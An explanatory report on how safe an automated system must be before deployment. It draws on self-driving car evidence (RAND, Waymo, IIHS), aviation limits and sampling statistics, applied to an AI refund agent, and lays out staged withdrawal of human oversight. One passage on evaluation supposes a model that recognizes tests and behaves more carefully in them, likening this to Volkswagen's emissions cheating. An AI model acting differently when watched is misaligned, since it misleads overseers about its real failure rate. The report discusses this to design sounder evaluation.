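*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, is the standard argument for a low threshold. It compares releasing cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

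| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% better) | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND explains that the model takes the user's assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, and calculates the resulting deaths. The results are therefore not forecasts. In these two scenarios, waiting delays near-perfect cars by only five years, so much of the difference in lives saved must come from the decades people take to replace their cars.

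This makes the argument weaker for agents. A shop can switch all its cases to an agent overnight, so if it waits a year, it loses roughly one year's benefit. It can also keep improving the agent while a clerk approves the payments, although data from supervised work has its own gaps.

Koopman and Widen object that early release may expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. A car that really is 10% safer doesn't increase total risk, so this objection applies mainly to cars that companies release before anyone can tell whether they are safer. Such a release is likely when the improvement is this small, because American drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles and a new fleet takes years to drive far enough to compare death rates.

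Kalra's conclusion was more cautious than the one people usually take from the report. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a self-driving company and said this had no influence on the work.

The average driver is also a poor benchmark in some ways. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a fleet could look far better than average just by using safe roads. Koopman and Widen add that a new car with automatic emergency braking may beat the average car, which is older and often lacks it, even if the new car's self-driving software is less safe than a human driving the same car. Another drawback, according to RAND's *With Driverless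 Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), is that manufacturers may make cars only as safe as the standard requires.

### As good as a careful human

Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a *Statement of safety principles* (2024) that aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall in Britain. The government opened a draft to consultation in June, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum at that level, which is higher than the average because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

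The department considered a higher standard but found that nobody had proposed a measurable definition of one. It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation with similar wording, and expected stricter rules to delay the cars and their benefits. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired.

The draft contains no numerical target. British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference in crashes, and crash records only become available once a car is in use. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police data is unreliable. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and staying within the limits of the design. One principle is that the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group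 of road users, which is close to what Koopman wants. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as one who could enter the training program for driving examiners.

Examiners can test a car's behavior before it carries anyone, which is an advantage over crash statistics. But the department assumes that cars that behave carefully in the tests will also crash rarely enough. Waymo's cars drive carefully by most measures and still passed stopped school buses. So the government must also check the fleet's actual record, and the Act requires it to publish a report each year.

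The refund shop could write a similar list. A careful clerk opens the delivery record before deciding, confirms the customer's identity before discussing an order, and asks a colleague when the rules don't cover the case. The agent's log records whether it took these steps in each case, so within days the shop can measure how often it does. An agent can take all these steps and still reach the wrong decision, so the list can only supplement a limit on failures.

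### Clearly better than humans

Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer. Others answered the same question about a human driver from a ride-hailing company. When the safety advantage was 75% or 90%, more people accepted the human driver than the self-driving car.

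This is partly because people overestimate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. Those who rated their own driving highly also demanded more of the car.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked separate groups in China and South Korea which risks they would accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. For deaths, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For property damage, they wanted them to be 3.5 times as safe in both countries, so people were somewhat less demanding when less was at stake.

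Such answers don't predict behavior well. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half of the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans continue to drive. Meeting the ratio may not increase public trust either. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) cites Waymo's figures showing that, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads. The cars are about 17 times as safe by this measure, but he writes that the data has not made the public trust them more.

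None of these surveys asked about refunds, and customers may not care who makes a $40 mistake. A margin over human performance is still useful to the shop because it allows for errors in measuring the agent and the clerks, and for faults that affect many cases at once, such as a bad update. Koopman and Widen point out that a margin of ten times or more would make the comparison with humans much simpler, because small differences in conditions would no longer matter, but would keep out systems that are already safer than people.

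### A ceiling on severe failures

A company can also set a limit on severe failures without comparing the agent with anyone. The limit can't be zero, because neither an agent nor a clerk could meet it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that regulation based on an absolute idea of safety leaves developers unsure what is legal and, in the worst case, keeps self-driving cars off the road.

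Aviation has long set its limits by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these limits for a failure in an airliner's systems:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
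| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure comes from a calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than that. Checking the combined rate of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

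The refund shop could set its limit the same way. If it will tolerate one data exposure a year, its limit is one in 365,000 cases. If it can think of nine ways an exposure could happen, it can divide that limit into ten equal shares, one for each of the nine and a tenth for those it hasn't thought of. Each share is then one in 3.65 million cases.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated failure rate. No single fault may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault seems. A calculated chance of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. When a system is too complex to test in every possible state, manufacturers must also follow strict development methods to avoid design errors. No comparably established methods exist for language models, so copying aviation's numbers without its other safeguards would be a mistake.

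IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four *safety integrity levels*. A function that works continuously or often must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and less than one per 100 million hours at level 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed to less than one in ten at level 1 and less than one in 10,000 at level 4.

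The required level depends on the risk. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several methods for choosing it, because industries differ. ABB, which makes such equipment, explains that a low failure rate is not enough to reach a level. The hardware must also meet rules on fault tolerance, and the designers must have used suitable methods.

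Both fields set a separate limit for each function because the same broken part can be harmless in one function and deadly in another. A failed entertainment screen has no safety effect, while the loss of flight controls could kill everyone on board. Both fields mostly count failures per hour because people are in danger for as long as the aircraft flies or the plant runs. A task score instead averages over functions, so a hundred easy passes can hide one severe failure. It also stays the same if the shop grows from 1,000 cases a day to 10,000, even though the number of data exposures rises tenfold.

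A company that meets a ceiling may still have to reduce risk further. English law requires companies to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and Britain's safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have done so (Ladkin, 2008). In practice, a company must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is the cost rule weighted in favor of the people at risk. If the shop counted each exposure at three times its estimated cost, the threshold for ending review would fall from 0.0057% to 0.0019%.

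### A human baseline for office work

Office mistakes often leave no record, unlike road crashes, which lead to police reports and insurance claims. The shop probably doesn't know how many refunds its clerks got wrong before it bought the agent. If it assumes the clerks made no mistakes, no agent will ever look good enough. Counting only complaints would understate both the clerks' mistakes and the agent's.

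The shop can measure the baseline by drawing 2,000 old cases at random and having two experienced graders decide each one again without seeing the original decision. A third person settles their disagreements. If the clerks were wrong in 40 cases, their failure rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The graders should also decide some of the agent's cases, mixed in without labels, so that they apply the same standard to both. If the two graders often disagree, the rules are probably unclear, and a small difference between the agent's and the clerks' failure rates means little.

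The shop could measure how well a careful clerk does by giving the same files to its best clerks, with enough time and no other work. Their failure rate might be 0.8%. Using that rate as the average would be a mistake, because the shop's clerks normally work under pressure.

The agent and the humans must also be compared on similar cases. Suppose clerks get 1% of ordinary cases and 6% of difficult ones wrong, and a fifth of all cases are difficult. Their overall failure rate is 2%. An agent that handles only ordinary cases and gets 1.5% of them wrong appears more reliable than the clerks, but it makes 50% more mistakes than they do on those cases.

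Data exposures are too rare for this method. If clerks expose data in one of every 50,000 cases, a sample of 2,000 cases will almost certainly contain no exposures. The shop would have to rely on its incident log, which undercounts exposures because some go unnoticed.

With these invented baselines, the standards give very different limits:

| Standard | Wrong refunds | Data exposures |
|---|---|---|
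| Cost rule | 1.9% | 0.0057% |
| Average clerk | 2% | 0.002% |
| Careful clerk | 0.8% | too rare to measure |
| Four times as good as the average clerk | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Ceiling of one exposure a year | – | 0.00027% |

The cost rule is a reasonable limit for wrong refunds, because the shop bears most of the cost of overpayments and can correct many of them. When the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss, so the shop has good reason to require the agent to do at least as well as a careful clerk. For data exposures, the ceiling is the better choice, because the cost rule would allow about 21 a year, three times as many as the clerks cause. However, showing directly that an agent meets the ceiling would take an enormous number of cases.

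The agent doesn't have to meet the ceiling by itself, because the ceiling applies to the whole function of replying to customers. Suppose a separate program compares every outgoing message with the customer's file and blocks 99% of the agent's exposures. The agent could then attempt an exposure in one of every 3,650 cases, or about two a week, and the shop would still have only one a year. This works only if the program catches 99% of the exposures the agent produces in use, which may be harder to spot than the ones the program's designers invented to test it.

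## Gathering enough evidence that severe failures are rare

The shop can easily set a limit of one data exposure a year, but showing that the refund agent meets it could take years. An agent that has never exposed a customer's data may be very safe, or the shop may not have run it long enough to see an exposure. A clean record still puts an upper bound on how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

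### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and one case doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, so

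*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. For wrong refunds, the cost rule gave a threshold of 1.9%, which about 157 cases without a failure are enough to support. Supporting the 0.0057% threshold for data exposures takes about 52,500 such cases, or 53 days of work. Supporting the ceiling of one exposure a year takes 1.1 million cases, or three years.

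Failures during the test raise the bound:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound | Cases needed for 1.9% | Cases needed for 0.0057% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 157 | 52,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 249 | 83,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 331 | 110,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 552 | 184,000 |

A single exposure on the last day of the 53-day test would raise the bound from 0.0057% to 0.0090%, and the shop would need another month of clean cases to bring it back down. The shop can't discard the bad run and retest the same agent, because an agent exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and with ten attempts it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. Starting again is fair only if the shop has fixed the agent, and then the clean cases from before the fix no longer count.

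A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a third of the permitted exposure rate has only a 37% chance of completing 52,500 cases without an exposure. To have an 80% chance, its exposure rate would need to be about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate. A longer test that allows one or two failures can pass more good agents without passing more bad ones.

Showing that a self-driving car is very unsafe takes far fewer miles of testing than showing that it rarely kills anyone. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles are plenty to reject a system like that.

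### How many miles a car would need

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, used the same formula to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car was at least that safe, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. The report also calculated the distance for less severe outcomes and harder questions:

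| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence as well, such as simulation, focused tests and pilot studies. They added that some uncertainty would remain even then.

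The calculations still hold, but the fleet in the example is out of date. Waymo's cars now cover 275 million miles in less than a year. They would still need about 35 years to drive 11 billion miles, and their software would change many times in that time.

### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, is far too low for anyone to verify by testing. Under the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 10,000 copies of the system running continuously for 34 years. Two papers from 1993 explain what this limit on testing means for software.

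In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether running several separately written programs, and letting them outvote a faulty one, could get around the problem. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But relying on that figure requires showing that the programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argued would take as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

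The refund shop faces the same problem with the program that checks outgoing messages. If the program blocks 99% of attempted exposures, the agent can attempt one in at most 1 of every 3,650 cases without exceeding the ceiling of one exposure a year. The shop could test the two parts separately. The agent would have to handle about 11,000 cases without attempting an exposure, and the program would have to block all of 300 planted exposures. That is far less work than running 1.1 million cases. But if both the agent and the program misread the same unusual address format, the program may block almost none of the real exposures.

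Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is only about even. The shop's 53 clean days would therefore give it roughly even odds of another 53.

### What earlier evidence can add

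The shop usually has other evidence, which it can include using Bayesian statistics. In the simplest version, earlier evidence counts as some number *m* of clean cases, so after *n* more the bound is about 3/(*m* + *n*). Suppose the agent's previous version handled 200,000 cases without exposing any data. The shop has to decide how much to discount those cases, because the formula doesn't determine it. If each counts as a tenth of a case, *m* is 20,000, and the new version needs 32,500 clean cases instead of 52,500. If each counts as half a case, *m* is 100,000, and the new version passes without handling any cases.

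Evidence about how the agent works can be stronger. Suppose the shop has restricted the agent to one customer's file at a time. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this makes exposures impossible and a 10% chance that the restriction has a gap that exposes data once in 10,000 cases. A more sceptical owner thinks a gap is as likely as not. Clean cases bring them closer together:

| Clean cases | Chance of a gap, first owner | Chance of a gap, sceptical owner |
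|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 4.7% |

But the owners agree only about the gap they imagined. If a different gap exposed data once in a million cases, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing 30,000 clean cases, so neither owner has learned much about whether such a gap exists. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion, that people can end up nearly certain a system almost never fails only if they were nearly certain at the start. Inspecting the access rules could justify that confidence better than another month of clean cases.

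### What breaks the calculation

Like the Good-Turing estimate, all these bounds assume that the trial resembles later use. A clean record from the spring gives no information about how the agent will handle Christmas gifts that someone other than the customer paid for. The shop can spread the trial over different seasons or exclude untested kinds of cases from the operating domain.

The number of cases can also overstate the evidence. If the shop writes 525 test complaints and rewords each one a hundred times, it has 52,500 trials but may have little more than 525 independent ones, which would give a bound of 0.57% instead of 0.0057%. Real cases also come in groups, for example when one late lorry causes 200 complaints. Pan and colleagues recommend widening the margins of error when failures cluster like this.

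Some failures go unnoticed. If the shop detects only half of its data exposures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, so the shop needs 105,000 cases. It can estimate this share by planting exposures among the messages its auditors check.

A change to the agent can make all the evidence out of date. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, began with a software update. Pan and colleagues argue that measured results support a claim only for the exact configuration that produced them, so a company should record every change to a prompt, model, tool or policy and retest whatever the change affects. If the agent's vendor replaced the model every six weeks, the shop could never finish a 53-day test. The shop could ask the vendor to keep the old model available for longer, or count the old cases as partial evidence, as in the Bayesian calculation. Running both versions on the same stored cases will reveal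 common differences but not a new failure that happens once in 20,000 cases.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people scored 0.92. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better in one. But if the refund agent recognized 80% of its trial cases and was more careful in those, only the other 10,500 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the bound would be 0.029%. Ordinary software can also cheat a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with programs that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until it ended. The best protection is to collect the evidence from real customers' cases while a clerk holds each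 payment, so that the agent sees exactly what it would see in later use.

### Why disengagement counts misled

For years, the most widely quoted numbers about self-driving cars came from California, which requires companies that test with a safety driver to report their *disengagements*. These are occasions when the software stops driving or the driver has to take over for safety. Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

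In the reports for 2019, Baidu ranked first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, compared with about 13,200 for Waymo. But Baidu had driven only 108,000 miles, with six disengagements, so the 95% interval for its figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. That interval includes Waymo's figure, which is based on 1.45 million miles, so the reports are not good evidence for ranking Baidu above Waymo.

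Larger samples would not have fixed the ranking. Companies chose their own roads and decided which takeovers counted. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet streets, or by telling its drivers to intervene later, even though that would make the tests more dangerous. A takeover that prevents a death also counts the same as one that only spares the passenger a slow merge.

A more useful method is to work out what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo did this by simulation in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle in only one event, which was simulated, after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. The mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which are common, but not in severe ones. The method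 also depends on the simulator correctly predicting what other drivers would have done.

The shop's equivalent of a disengagement is a payment that the clerk rejects. If rejections fall from 50 a day to 20, the agent may have improved, or the clerk may be checking less carefully. The shop has to grade a sample of the agent's original drafts to find out which.

### Waymo's crash record

Once cars drove without anyone at the wheel, researchers could compare their actual crashes with those of human drivers. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) analyzed 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that study's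 results as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

A second peer-reviewed paper from Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

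Waymo has since continued the comparison on its public safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

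The counts follow from the rates and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so chance has little effect on the benchmark, but the intervals ignore any errors in how it counts crashes.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

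The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against a benchmark of 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where a car can be hit from behind even if it never runs into anyone. Waymo had 88 of those with injuries, against a benchmark of 169.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes during manual driving, and events that weren't really crashes. They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful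 cases included.

Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. For crashes that involved cyclists, the estimated rate was 19% higher than for humans, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo later reported nine cyclist injury crashes against a benchmark of 65, which suggests that the higher estimate was due to chance, although the later figures count a different set of crashes.

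### Criticisms and replies

Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. Weighting the benchmark by location addresses much of this objection, but not all of it. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes hourly human mileage for these areas, and none of its cities in the comparison gets much snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. The results are therefore good evidence about city streets in mild climates, but they don't cover freeways, where California barred Waymo in November 2026.

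Differences in reporting bias the comparison in both directions. Companies must report scrapes that a person would ignore, while drivers often don't report real crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. But the companies also write the accounts that researchers read. Jang had a language model identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. The damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them because it tended to follow the company's wording.

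Human readers could make a similar mistake, but the mistake would have to be large to reverse the IIHS result. The federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the comparison, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

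Another objection is that Waymo's employees wrote the studies with the best results. Waymo replies that journals reviewed the methods, and that anyone can recalculate the results from its data and the federal crash reports. IIHS's result answers the objection better, because its researchers chose their own method and reached the same general conclusion, but they also relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

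Empty cars also have fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty, and Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers most of this objection by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone.

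The evidence on deaths remains the weakest part of the record. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but by the rule of three its true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million, almost three times the human rate. At the human rate, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal involvements, so Waymo would need to have had at most one over that distance to show that it is better. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report on deaths separately. Instead, it offers its results on serious injuries and a study of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the outcomes come from Waymo's simulator, and the study covers only crashes that humans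 had caused, not new kinds that the software might cause.

All these figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and that research on earlier safety features combined data even from different manufacturers. Combining versions makes sense for measuring the effect of the whole program, but not for judging the latest release. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo has about four injury crashes a week, so a release that doubled the rate would be noticeable within about a month. Serious-injury crashes happen only about once every 15 weeks, so a release that doubled their rate could go unnoticed for a year or more.

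Streetsblog USA (2026) considered human drivers far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, and write that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a car safe. In simulation, Waymo compares its software with a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. It can't make that comparison on the road because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough beforehand, using a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses crash records only afterwards, to check that decision.

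### Evidence an agent's operator could collect

The refund shop can copy most of this. It needs to count cases as well as failures, record the agent's exact configuration for each case, and measure its own clerks' failure rate for comparison. Its independent graders should work from the original files, not from the agent's account of what it did.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
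| Wrong refunds in fewer than 1.9% of cases | 1,000 randomly chosen cases with at most 11 wrong refunds |
| Data exposures in fewer than 0.0057% of cases | 52,500 cases with every message checked and no exposure |
| At most one exposure a year after the message check | 11,000 cases with no attempted exposure, and 300 realistic planted exposures, all blocked |

One person could grade the 1,000 cases in about two weeks, at four minutes each. Checking 52,500 messages by hand would take much longer, so the shop would probably use software for the first pass and have people check a sample. Near misses, like minor collisions between cars, are common enough that the shop could tell from its log within days whether a new version is worse, though a low count can't prove that exposures are rare.

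Unlike Waymo, the shop can hold real payments and messages until someone has checked them, so it can gather evidence about severe failures without harming customers, as long as the checks work. The shop has nothing like Waymo's fleet, but its vendor might. If 50 shops used the same agent at 1,000 cases a day each, they would together handle 1.1 million cases in 22 days, enough to support the ceiling of one exposure a year per shop without relying on the message check. The vendor would have to collect case and failure counts from every shop, and the shops would need the same model and tools and similar rules. An exposure at any one shop would then count against the agent at all 50.

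## Withdrawing oversight in stages

The shop needs evidence from real customers' cases before it can let the refund agent act alone, but it can't collect all of that evidence while a clerk approves everything. Car companies faced the same problem, so they removed the driver gradually. They gave the cars a little more freedom, measured the results, and put a person back when the results were bad.

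### What California required of driverless cars

A self-driving car company usually starts by testing in simulation and on closed courses, then drives on public roads with a safety driver. Next it sends out cars with nobody at the wheel, either empty or with employees as passengers. After that it offers the public rides in a small area, and later adds more streets, higher speeds and worse weather.

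In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. CPUC (2022) describes four passenger permits, which differ in whether the car has a safety driver and whether the service is a free pilot or may charge. The table shows how Waymo progressed in San Francisco, with permit dates from CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The last column gives the DMV's current requirements, from its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. These requirements date from April 2026, so Waymo didn't have to meet them for its first permits.

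| Stage | Waymo in San Francisco | Requirement since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the car | Public rides from August 2021, with fares from February 2022 | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the operating domain; trained drivers; a safety case |
| No driver, employees only | March 2022 | 50,000 miles with a safety driver throughout the domain; a link to remote staff |
| No driver, free public rides | Permit in November 2022 | The same |
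| No driver, paid rides | Permit in August 2023 | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver; cars that can't drive themselves outside the domain |
| Freeways | Public rides from November 2025 until the ban of November 2026 | 25,000 test miles in the new domain; an updated safety case |

The earlier rules relied heavily on the companies' own judgment. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied they were safe. But each permit set specific limits. In February 2022, Waymo could carry paying passengers at any hour at up to 65 mph, and Cruise only between 10 pm and 6 am at up to 30 mph. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

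California DMV rules now require at least 100,000 test miles, half with a safety driver and half without, before an ordinary car can enter paid driverless service. Waymo's whole fleet covers 50,000 miles in about 80 minutes. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash show only that a car has fewer than about 60 such crashes per million miles, while human drivers have about four. The mileage rules can therefore keep out only very unsafe cars, so most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

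A company needs a new approval to change the area, road type, hours, vehicle model or weather limits, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. It doesn't need one for a software update, although an update started Waymo's school-bus failures. Leaving updates out is defensible because requiring approval for every one would also delay safety fixes, but it lets the company decide how much to retest.

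### Four stages for the refund agent

The refund agent can go through similar stages. The numbers below are illustrative, and the audit sizes follow from the earlier calculations.

| | 1. Beside the clerks | 2. Proposals | 3. Small refunds alone | 4. Wider domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads cases; can't pay or send anything | Drafts a decision and a message for a clerk to approve | Pays ordinary returns and triggers fixed replies | Adds one kind of case at a time |
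| Spending limit | $0 | $0 without approval | $50 a refund, $10,000 a day | Rises by at most half at a time |
| Undo | Not needed | Clerk can take back an approval for an hour | Shop holds payments for 24 hours | The same |
| Audit | 1,000 random decisions | 50 drafts a day, plus planted errors | 50 payments a day | The same, with extra cases of the new kind |
| Evidence to advance | At most 11 wrong refunds in the 1,000 | The same for ordinary returns under $50, and a measured catch rate | The same in 1,000 audited payments, and no data exposure | The same for each new kind |
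| Event that forces a return | – | A data exposure in a draft: back to stage 1 until fixed | Seven wrong refunds in a week's audit, or any data exposure: back to stage 2 | The same, for the affected kind or for all |

Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's job as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its access as they would an untrusted program's. In the shop, the payment system should therefore enforce the limits.

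In the first stage, the agent decides the same cases as the clerks and nothing it does reaches a customer, so its mistakes do no harm. But the test has the same weakness as replaying a recorded drive. If the agent asks a question that the clerk didn't ask, nobody knows what the customer would have answered. In the second stage, the agent's messages are sent once a clerk approves them, which shows how customers respond to the agent's own questions.

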